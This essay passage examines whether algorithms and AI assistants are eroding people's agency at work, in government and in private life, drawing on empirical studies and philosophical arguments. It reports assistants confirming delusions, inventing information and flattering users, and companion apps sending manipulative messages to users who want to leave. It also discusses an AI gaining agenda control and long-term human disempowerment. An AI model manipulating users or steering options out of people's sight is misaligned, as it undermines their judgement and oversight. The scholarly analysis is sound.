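Scandals are a poor guide to how often officials defer to algorithms, because cases that went well don't lead to inquiries. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on such deference in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers at a school after seeing a prediction and signs that it might be mistaken. Some saw the prediction from an algorithm and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

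The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither pattern. It took place soon after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination.

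This is evidence against the idea that people are especially prone to defer to machines, but they may still defer too much to advisers of every kind. The participants also considered only one imaginary case, with no queue of people waiting.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse use a risk score to help decide which cases to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the recommendation. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and evidently used them.

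Polish job centres come much closer to Danaher's prediction. From 2014 a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that staff had little time for each person, worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, and tended to regard the computer as objective. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

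Careful staff would rarely overrule a program that was nearly always right, so a low rate of changes doesn't prove that officials have stopped thinking. But a short questionnaire is unlikely to sort people correctly 99 times in 100. The staff in Allegheny differed from those in Poland mainly in what they knew and what their managers expected, which suggests that job design matters more than a general tendency to trust machines.

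Judges have the most freedom to ignore a risk score, and they often do. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky after a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them got worse results than if they had followed it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

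So the judges clearly don't just approve the algorithm's recommendations, but most of them made worse predictions when they overrode it. As in the chess example, this gives governments a reasonable but not conclusive argument for wanting more deference. Angelova and colleagues measured whether defendants misbehaved after release. A judge may also care that a man will lose his job if he spends three weeks in jail, so some of her apparent errors may be deliberate choices.

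### Officials who use language models

Language models are newer than risk scores, and can summarise a file, draft a decision and supply reasons for it. Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, surveyed 938 people in British public services and found that 22% used such tools. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and the participants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, mostly on routine tasks such as drafting and summarising.

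Neither finding shows whether officials defer to what the model writes, and a draft could affect them quite differently from a score. An official who sees only a score of 17 knows she has been given no reasons. A refusal letter with four fluent paragraphs of reasons looks as if somebody has already thought about the case. Unlike the Dutch officials, she can check those reasons against the file, but the letter may make her less likely to do so.

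In 2025, two American federal judges each withdrew a ruling that a member of staff had used AI to help draft. The rulings contained serious errors, including false quotations or facts that did not belong to the case. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes because they knew the facts and had a reason to read closely, but a person who is refused housing benefit usually has no lawyer to check the decision.

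Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they show that a judge can sign reasoning nobody in the court has checked. This is a purer example of rubber-stamping than any in the research on risk scores.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a general reason to expect slow change. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people and organisations take to adopt those products and change how they work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around the motors.

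They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations need evidence of safety and regulators demand it. Courts' continued use of simple statistical tools is consistent with this. They also think that as machines do more of the work, people will keep control by moving into new roles, with a growing part of human jobs consisting of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and checking the results.

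Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that capable models are not enough to transform work. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, five in six American employees did not use AI daily, and Lichtenberg reports that only 25% of business establishments used it at all. Employment has hardly changed.

The strongest evidence against them comes from early adopters of AI. The AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from a quarter to three-quarters in well under three years, and by its own account the company completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier. Firms are also adopting AI slightly faster than they expected, by 2.3 percentage points over six months. AI may be speeding up its own development too. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration from this in October, but in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called it a major factor in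 the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a software company faces unusually few obstacles to automation. Its staff understand the tools, it can test code before using it, and it needs no regulator's approval to change how it works. A hospital or a benefits office can't change as quickly. This answer is persuasive for 2026, but it is only a reason to expect a delay, and Danaher's argument would still hold if the delay lasted thirty years.

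Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control matters more to the dispute, and slow adoption does not show that it is true. An official who monitors a system controls it only if she can tell when it is wrong and is allowed to stop it. The staff in Allegheny could tell when their system was wrong and were largely allowed to stop it. The Dutch officials, whose job was also to check what the program had selected, could not tell when it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that more people will supervise machines, but having that job does not show that a person exercises any agency.

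### Who has lost what

Among workers, the losses so far fall mostly on people in a few occupations and on young people trying to enter them. A graduate who can't get a first job in software loses a wage and the years in which she would have learned to take responsibility for other people's systems. Most employees have kept their jobs and still make their own decisions at work. The main exceptions are people who already take their instructions from software, such as warehouse staff, and recent AI has had little to do with their situation.

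In government, officials who handle large numbers of similar cases have lost the most agency, particularly where they have little time and can't see the reasons for an automated recommendation. Judges and social workers have lost very little. Citizens who can't dispute an unexplained score have also lost some agency, and those who depend on benefits encounter automated systems more often than wealthier people do.

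Ordinary citizens have, if anything, become more active in politics. In the United States, fear for jobs is one reason for a campaign against data centres, which became an issue in the 2026 elections. Cameron cites a count by J.P. Morgan Asset Management in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development. These votes decide where companies may build, not how an employer or a benefits office uses the software, and a company that loses in one county can try the next. Still, people who felt threatened by automation organised, voted and won in politics, the domain that Danaher expected to narrow second.

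Mostly, the same people have not lost both outlets, which also matters for his argument. The dismissed designer can campaign and vote as before, and the official who approves the computer's recommendations still has a salary, colleagues and time to attend a meeting in the evening. The most likely exception is a call-centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot, applies for benefits, and finds that a program has flagged her claim and that the official in charge of it can't tell her why.

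## Whether people hand over their private decisions

The call-centre worker has no say in whether a program checks her benefits claim, but she can decide whether to ask an AI assistant for advice on answering her sister's angry message or leaving her boyfriend. Danaher's argument depends on most people handing over a great many decisions like these, because private life is where they can still exercise agency once automation has reduced it at work and in government. Hardly anyone forces them to, so whether they do depends mostly on what they want and whether they act as they intend to.

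### Temptation and the experience machine

Chan accepts that assistants will tempt people, but he points out that Danaher gives no evidence that most people will give in. People could exercise their agency by deciding not to rely on assistants too much. The assistants in Danaher's argument would make almost all of a person's decisions and supply her motivation, and Chan doubts that most people would allow anything so intrusive.

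Chan supports this with a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like, and asks whether they should plug in for life. Philosophers mostly use it to argue that pleasure isn't all that matters. Chan cares more about whether people *would* plug in. Many readers think they wouldn't, because they want to live their own lives and to actually have character traits such as courage, not just the experience of having them. Chan expects that people would refuse to let an assistant run their lives for the same reasons.

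But Nozick's readers face one obvious choice that settles the rest of their lives, whereas people take up an assistant one task at a time. A woman who would never let software run her marriage might still let it word a text message in March, choose an anniversary present in May and tell her who was right in an argument in July, without ever facing the choice that Nozick's readers reject.

Chan admits that people who intend to resist may give in when tested. He answers that the burden of proof lies with Danaher, who claims that most people will become passive. That is fair, but Danaher's prediction could still come true even though he hasn't proved it.

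Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that once machines decide much better than people do, it will be illogical for people to decide for themselves only to get worse results. He expects people to hand over their decisions for this reason, which has little to do with weak will. He compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who can't look after her own interests. But Krook also holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. If that is true, someone who makes her own choices and does slightly worse is not being illogical. His prediction is most plausible for decisions in which only the result matters, such as choosing a pension fund.

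People don't always defer to a better adviser, either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors with access to it would have done much better by copying its answers, but evidently most of them didn't.

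Other people, facing less familiar problems, defer more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to test whether they think past their first intuition. They could consult an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers varied. Good advice improved people's scores, while bad advice made them do worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But a puzzle in an experiment matters little to the person solving it, and people might think harder about a private decision, such as whether to leave a partner.

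### What people ask an assistant to do

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in real conversations. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This depends on how she deals with her circumstances, not on how good they are, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values can be empowered in this sense.

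Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could leave her beliefs about the forest alone but press her to rank economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't rank them that way. Or, short of time, she could ask it to write her public comment and submit something that doesn't express her view.

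A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Language models read 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations. The models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales: how far Claude might distort the person's beliefs, how far they left moral judgements to Claude, and how far they let Claude choose or carry out actions that involved their values. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

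Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which people delegated moral judgements or actions to Claude were less common, though each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, compared with about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of all Claude use, which partly explains why the overall rate is low. Problems are most common in the areas of private life where Danaher hopes people can still exercise their agency.

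These rates are per conversation, not per person. If every conversation about relationships had an independent 8% chance of a moderate or severe rating, someone who had ten would have a 57% chance of at least one such rating. But the cases probably cluster among people who rely on Claude heavily, so they affect a smaller share of users than independent chances would imply.

The figure for severe distortion of beliefs is also a poor measure of the passivity that worries Danaher. People who came to believe in conspiracies with Claude's encouragement were misguided, but they often became more active. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements. A man who lets Claude arrange his whole life, on the other hand, isn't disempowered on this definition if he understands what is going on and Claude's choices fit his values, though Danaher would say that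 he barely exercises his agency.

Delegating actions comes closer to Danaher's concern, and it seems to have been the most common problem once moderate cases are included. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations in which it was moderate or severe, compared with 7,883 for moral judgements and 7,200 for distorted beliefs. If those were all such cases in the sample, people delegated actions to at least a moderate degree in about nine conversations in a thousand. Some had Claude write a series of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending each one. They usually asked for this help themselves and seldom objected to what they got.

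About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a person had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. People who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is a problem for Danaher's milder 2018 view, which relied on people's own judgement of whether their choices had made them happy. Someone may well be pleased with a message when she sends it and ashamed of it a week later. If companies train assistants to earn approval at the end of a conversation, they could encourage the kind of help that people later regret. Conversations with moderate or severe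 potential also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gives feedback could explain that.

On balance, this evidence favours Chan for now, because nearly all the conversations showed no serious sign that people were surrendering their judgement. But the conversations all come from one company's product in a single week a year ago. People who used Claude mainly for programming may rely on it for more personal matters as it improves.

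### Why people keep using assistants despite their worries

People may also hand over decisions because doing so makes them feel more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin) between April and July 2025. Forty of the 51 mostly used ChatGPT, and the main participants all used a chatbot every day. These main participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. In each city, four of them were also interviewed alongside a friend or relative, and four gave another interview later. Google paid for the research and employs several of the authors.

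Participants most often said that AI had strengthened their ability to shape their own lives. Koh, a father in Singapore, used it to learn about support for his autistic son, so he could judge whether the clinicians knew what they were doing. This is a clear gain in moral agency, since he took more responsibility for his son's care than he could have without help. Valerie, who works in budgeting, took two-hour lunches with her colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. She gave her freed attention to other people, whereas the students in the memory experiments used theirs for another list of words.

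These perceived gains mattered more to people than mistakes did. A chatbot promised Rhonda, an American business owner, a presentation for investors, but failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including recognising spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult.

Many participants also feared that they were becoming dependent on AI. Travis, an American who used it for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Valerie worried that AI might become too convenient. Yet participants generally did not plan to change how they used it. This is the gap between intention and behaviour that Chan concedes might exist, at least among people who already use AI every day. The study can't show how common the gap is, because anyone who had refused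 to rely on a chatbot was unlikely to take part.

People also differed in which matters they would take to AI. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used it for administration and thought it neither useful nor possible to rely on it for sensitive personal matters. Angela, an American with several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She consulted a chatbot about her grief, her diet, her boyfriend and her manager, and said her former best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. So the readers who would refuse Nozick's machine may be a poor guide to people like Angela, because someone with savings, a secure job and close friends can do without help that she badly needs.

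Nobody checked whether these gains were real. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of them may be illusory, or may come at the expense of abilities that people will want later. They also define agency as the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world, which differs from how Danaher uses the word. Teddy, a salesman, used AI to analyse an interviewer's personality from a LinkedIn profile and plan how to handle the conversation. He became more effective, but it's hard to see how he took more responsibility for anyone. Participants who felt more powerful also rarely felt that way about society. A German participant called Elsa said "I can't stop it" about AI's effects.

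### Companions and advice

People can ask for advice and still make the decision themselves. A girl who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend may think about it more carefully than she would have alone. But Freire and colleagues cite experiments in which a chatbot's flattery or ready agreement influenced people's decisions and reinforced their misconceptions. If the chatbot always takes the girl's side, she may find it harder to understand her friend's point of view.

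Some companies also make it harder for people to limit their use. De Freitas and colleagues, whose research Freire and colleagues review, found that some companion apps sent manipulative messages when users said they wanted to leave. The app Flourish did not, so companies can evidently choose not to send them. Chan expects people to decide against relying on assistants too much, but users of products like these would have to keep to that decision under pressure.

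Another study in the same review covered 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities. Users with fewer friends and acquaintances offline were more likely to want company from it, and those who used it for company had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively. Isolated people may be more likely to turn to chatbots for company, so these results don't show that chatbots harm people or replace their friends.

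An AI companion can also take up moral effort that would do more good elsewhere. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis of 582 posts about mental health by users of the companion app Replika. Some users believed the chatbot had needs, felt obliged to meet them, and occasionally put those needs before their own. They were conscientious, patient and willing to make sacrifices rather than passive, but nobody benefited unless the chatbot has feelings.

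### Is there a moral skill to lose?

So far, people seem to delegate only some of their private decisions, which leaves them free to make the rest. It would be more serious if delegating decisions also made people worse at making them. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor called this possibility moral deskilling. Sociologists had long debated whether automation devalued the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans, and Vallor asked whether technology could do something similar to moral skills. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

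Vallor thinks technology could also improve people's moral skills, but that markets and culture currently do little to make this happen. In a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she argues that automation has historically opened up new and richer domains in the end, but that present conditions may disrupt this pattern. People who lost one outlet for their skill might then have fewer new ones to turn to than earlier generations did.

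Green compares moral skill to flying. Airlines use the autopilot for the uneventful middle of a flight but leave take-off and landing to the pilots, who need to stay in practice for the hardest parts. Much of morality also needs little thought. Most people find it easy not to steal, for example, but they need skill for hard cases such as resisting pressure to do wrong. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that some people do the reverse, managing the easy parts of a relationship themselves and handing over the break-up or the confrontation with a parent.

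The damage would be limited if moral skill were specific to particular activities. Some of it clearly is. A district nurse who knows what to look for in a sick man's kitchen notices that he has stopped eating, but she might miss the signs that a colleague is being bullied. Other moral skills seem more general. A man who has learned to give his staff bad news honestly and kindly may find it easier to do the same with his daughter.

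Whether moral skill is general or specific to a domain matters as much to Danaher's critics as to Danaher. If it is general, a loss in one domain can spread to others, but practice in one domain can also maintain the skill for all of them. If it is specific, losses stay where they occur, but practice elsewhere won't restore them. The research on whether passivity at work spills over into politics is too mixed to settle the matter, and it measured how active people were rather than how well they made moral decisions.

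In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher examines the writer Nicholas Carr's evidence for a general decline. In one experiment, van Nimwegen and colleagues asked people to solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. People whose software showed them which moves the rules allowed were quicker at first. Those without this help later made fewer wrong moves, and eight months afterwards they remembered better how to solve the puzzle. But these people were learning something new, so the experiment shows that help can stop people from acquiring a skill, not that they lose one they already have. It is therefore more relevant to a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot how to word a condolence letter, and may never learn how, than to a widow who has written such letters before.

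### Endoscopists who worked with AI and then without it

To find out whether people lose an established skill, researchers need to test them before they use AI and again later without it. The best-known attempt studied endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues carried out the study at several Polish centres and published it in 2025, and Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

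The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may have caused the fall in detection rates. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors may therefore have had less time for each patient. Detection rates also fell more at centres where they had started higher. Budzyń and colleagues found this surprising, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that does unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next.

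Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
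|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors showed no significant change either. Their results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23% at worst, which would be slightly smaller than the Polish fall.

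The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not conclusive. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. People are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using. The two results would be compatible if deskilling depended on how much people relied on the machine to do the looking.

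Either way, spotting polyps is very different from moral judgement. Moral judgement also involves noticing what matters, but nobody can count how often someone fails to notice that their spouse is unhappy. Even for ordinary mental skills, Freire and colleagues conclude that whether less practice leads to lasting loss "remains an open empirical question". They mention a survey in which people who used AI more did worse at critical thinking, but each person was surveyed only once, so the explanation may be that people who dislike hard thinking are quicker to delegate it.

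### When an assistant replaces something valuable

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher also distinguishes between tasks that matter for their results and tasks that matter because a person does them with conscious attention. When friends divide a restaurant bill, they want the right total and don't mind if a phone works it out. If someone asks her partner to text when he has arrived safely, she wants the information, so an automatic message will do. But a best man who hires someone to write his speech seems not to care enough about his friend, however good the speech is.

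He suggests avoiding an assistant if the task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill is likely to spread widely, and the practical benefits are slight. Otherwise, he thinks people can easily exaggerate the harm. He also suggests that they consider how likely they are to have to manage without the assistant, and whether they object to the motives of the company behind it.

The help Koh got passes this test easily. Better care for his son is a large practical benefit, and he judged the clinicians himself. The scripted love letters do badly, because the recipient presumably wants to know what the sender thinks. That would also explain why people who regretted such messages complained that the words weren't theirs.

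Many tasks have both kinds of value. A daughter who asks an assistant to compare care homes for her father wants accurate information about staffing and fees, but he may also want to know that she has thought about where he would be happy. Danaher recommends that people do such tasks themselves at least some of the time, so that the assistant doesn't take them over completely. The daughter could let the assistant draw up a list of homes and then visit them with her father.

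Danaher also argues that assistants can help people think about more important things. Research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggests that people who are short of money or time focus so hard on the shortage that they think less clearly about everything else. An assistant that took over some of their planning could free them to deal with the shortage itself. Angela's account is consistent with this argument, but it also shows how much of their lives people in her position may hand over.

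Danaher's test works less well for moral tasks. He sees little to regret in delegating problems he doesn't enjoy solving, as long as the results are as good. But people often act most responsibly when they do something they don't enjoy, such as ringing a difficult aunt every Sunday. She might be happy to talk to a machine that sounded like her nephew, and her nephew would be glad of the free hour, but he would have stopped looking after her. Danaher does allow social norms to help decide which tasks are valuable in themselves, and ringing the aunt would have to be one of them.

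Danaher also argues that wanting people to do such things themselves is harder to defend when they already do much of it without thinking. If a man says "I love you too" from habit while reading the news, it is hard to see why that is better than letting an app reply. Danaher considers several answers, including that a person has more control over a habit than over a company's software, but he finds none of them decisive. The example also shows that people who delegate a task lose only as much moral agency as they would have exercised in doing it. The man loses very little if an app replies for him, but someone who would have stopped reading, noticed that his wife sounded sad, and asked her why would lose much more.

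## When losses in several domains become a loss for a civilisation

A husband who lets an app tell his wife that he loves her loses a little agency. If ten million husbands do the same, it isn't obvious that this harms anything beyond their marriages. Calling it a loss for a civilisation requires explaining what the civilisation depends on and how separate losses could damage that.

### Does a liberal society need people to use their agency?

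Danaher gives three reasons for calling agency foundational, drawn from virtue ethics, the liberal state and the history of moral progress. Each implies that a society loses something when people stop exercising agency. According to virtue ethics, people develop good traits by acting, so those who seldom act can't live well, however comfortable they are.

Political theories that base the state's authority on an agreement between citizens need people to exercise their agency by agreeing. Danaher also expects rights to liberty to seem less important if agency declines, and he thinks people who stopped expressing their agency would undermine what campaigners for slaves and women achieved.

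One reply is that liberal rights protect a capacity even when people seldom use it. A woman who has never left her county still has the right to travel. People would remain moral agents, as Danaher accepts, so the basis for these rights would survive. The idea of a social contract may survive too, because many versions of it depend only on what people *would* agree to.

The reply works less well against his prediction about how important rights will seem. If hardly anyone attends planning hearings, a council can abolish them without much protest, and the one resident who needed a hearing loses a right that is still justified. It is uncertain how often rights are lost this way. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, yet there is no serious movement to abolish juries.

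Another objection is that many societies have lasted for centuries while denying most of their members a say. From 1649 to 1861, Russian serfs could not legally move without their landlord's permission and had no voice in government, yet Russia became a great power in that time. In classical Athens, women and slaves had no vote, and Aristotle, the most influential virtue ethicist, defended slavery. Virtue ethics alone therefore doesn't require most people to have much agency.

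These examples show that a civilisation can survive without widespread freedom to act, but Danaher doesn't deny that. He is concerned with the values of modern liberal states. If Britain introduced serfdom and prospered, most people would still say it had lost something central.

The comparison with serfs is also imperfect. Serfs had very few rights, but they exercised moral agency when they raised children, settled village disputes and decided whether to share food in a bad year. Their landlords needed their labour too. There is no historical example of a society in which most people seldom exercise agency and nobody needs them.

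The historical reason supports the worry that people will lose influence more than the worry that they will stop exercising their agency. Slaveholders denied people's agency by force, and someone who willingly leaves decisions to a machine has not suffered that wrong. A woman who stays at home on election day doesn't undo the work of the suffragettes. But if the government no longer responds to anyone's vote, she has lost much of what they won for her, even if she always votes.

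### Six conditions

Whether separate losses of agency add up to a general one depends on how many outlets they affect, how severely, and for what share of people. It also depends on whether one cause affects all the outlets, whether each loss worsens the next, and whether people can reverse the losses. Danaher's argument and the gradual disempowerment thesis rely on different combinations of these factors.

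| Condition | Danaher: a loss of values | Kulveit and colleagues: a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets affected | Nearly all the major ones | The economy, the state and culture; private life may stay active |
| Depth | People still act, but seldom | People can no longer change what institutions do |
| Share of people | Most | Nearly everyone |
| One cause acts on all | Makes the loss likelier, but not essential | Similar incentives must act on each institution |
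| Each loss worsens the next | Not essential | Essential |
| Irreversible | Not essential | Essential for the worst outcome |

The claim that agency lost in one area moves to others requires at least one major outlet to stay open to most people. It meets Kulveit and colleagues' objection only if that outlet also gives people some influence.

The share of people who lose influence matters because one group can lose it without any loss to the civilisation. Britain's landed aristocracy lost most of its political power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but other people gained it. *human empowerment in an ai society* distinguishes three outcomes: power may pass to a few actors, as in a dictatorship; every actor may lose power at once, like countries trapped in an arms race that none of them wanted; or human ideas and culture may stop shaping the future. A dictatorship leaves a few people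 in control, so whether it counts as a loss for the civilisation depends on whether we mean humanity as a whole or most of its members.

The depth of a loss is hard to judge because people's influence can shrink faster than the number of people involved. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) is an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who modelled this with the mathematician Alvin Moon. They used social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to examine how many humans and AIs belong to the coalitions that can settle a question.

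Suppose, for example, that a committee of five people decides by majority vote, so any three who agree can win. There are ten such groups of three. If an AI takes one seat, only four all-human groups remain. If AIs take two seats, one remains, so the humans still have a majority but can win without an AI's vote only if all three agree. If AIs take a third seat, the humans can no longer win without an AI's vote.

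Boudreaux also describes a subtler loss, which he calls agenda control. If an AI chooses which options the five members see, they never find out what it left out. Counting human votes would not reveal this loss, because all five members might be human.

People's options for dealing with these losses depend on whether the losses only share a cause or also worsen one another. If cheap AI causes each loss separately, a law that slows automation would ease all of them. But if losing work also reduces people's influence over the government, they may find it harder to get that law passed.

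Wolff and de-Shalit use the term "corrosive disadvantages" for losses that lead to others. In *Disadvantage* (2007), they argue that governments should look for these first, because preventing one also prevents those that follow from it. They also think a society treats its members less equally when disadvantages cluster, with the same people doing badly in one area of life after another.

Losing a job could be corrosive in this sense, since a claims handler may also lose the income that let her refuse a bad landlord and the colleague who would have invited her to a campaign meeting. Being driven to work by a machine probably isn't corrosive, because she can be as considerate to her colleagues as before. The studies of unemployment and politics suggest that job loss can lead to other losses, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

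### Which people lose which outlets

Suppose automation closes off three outlets for agency (work, public life and private life), each to 40% of people. If the three losses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4% of people, lose all three outlets. Another 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, keep all three, so 78.4% lose at least one. If the same people lose each outlet, 40% lose all three and everyone else loses none. The losses could also be spread so that nobody loses all three.

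| Outlets a person loses | Independent losses | Same people each time | Spread as widely as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 60% | 0% |
| One | 43.2% | 0% | 80% |
| Two | 28.8% | 0% | 20% |
| All three | 6.4% | 40% | 0% |
| At least one | 78.4% | 40% | 100% |

In every column, each domain is closed to 40% of people, and the average person loses 1.2 outlets. Separate surveys of each domain would therefore give the same results in all three cases, even though the share of people with no outlet ranges from zero to 40%. Distinguishing the cases requires surveying the same people about all three domains.

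Corrosive disadvantages push a society from the first column towards the second. Suppose 40% of people lose work, 70% of those also lose public life, and 70% of those who lose both also lose private life. The share who lose all three is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 19.6%, about three times what it would be if the losses were independent. The overall rates of loss in public and private life could still be 40% each, if people who kept their other outlets were less likely to lose these.

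The number of outlets also matters, and counting care, friendship and worship separately brings it to six. If 40% of people lose each outlet and the losses are independent, only about 0.4% lose all six. If the same people lose out each time, the figure is still 40%, however many outlets there are. The outlets that Danaher leaves out therefore weaken his argument a great deal only if losses are scattered across people.

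Neither 6.4% nor 40% is most people, so neither case fully matches the crisis he describes. The clustered case would still be alarming for a liberal society, because 40% of its members would live mainly as recipients while the rest carried on as before. It would worry Kulveit and colleagues less, since the other 60% could still steer the state, although they might not use it to help those who had lost everything.

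In the example, an outlet is either open or closed, and the example leaves aside how far a person's gains in one domain can offset her losses in another. Most real losses are partial. An official who follows a program's recommendations still has some outlet at work if she trains new colleagues.

### Low influence and permanent loss

A society might have little control over its institutions for a generation and then regain it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it.

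Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities, though they don't claim that anyone can yet measure either. *H* is how much effective agency people have now, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). *Q* is the probability that people will keep or regain meaningful agency, given some hazardous process that involves AI, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*.

Suppose two countries automate their tax offices so thoroughly that *H* in that area is 0.2 in both. The first still trains inspectors, can cancel its contract with the supplier, and has courts that can suspend the system. The second has no inspectors left and no other supplier. *Q* might be 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the chance of permanent loss would be 10% in the first and 50% in the second, although citizens have equally little influence in both today.

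On Sienicki and Sienicki's account, a society can delegate many decisions, depend heavily on machines and lose control for a time without being permanently disempowered. Failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that people never will. Anyone who predicts permanent loss therefore has to explain what would keep people from recovering.

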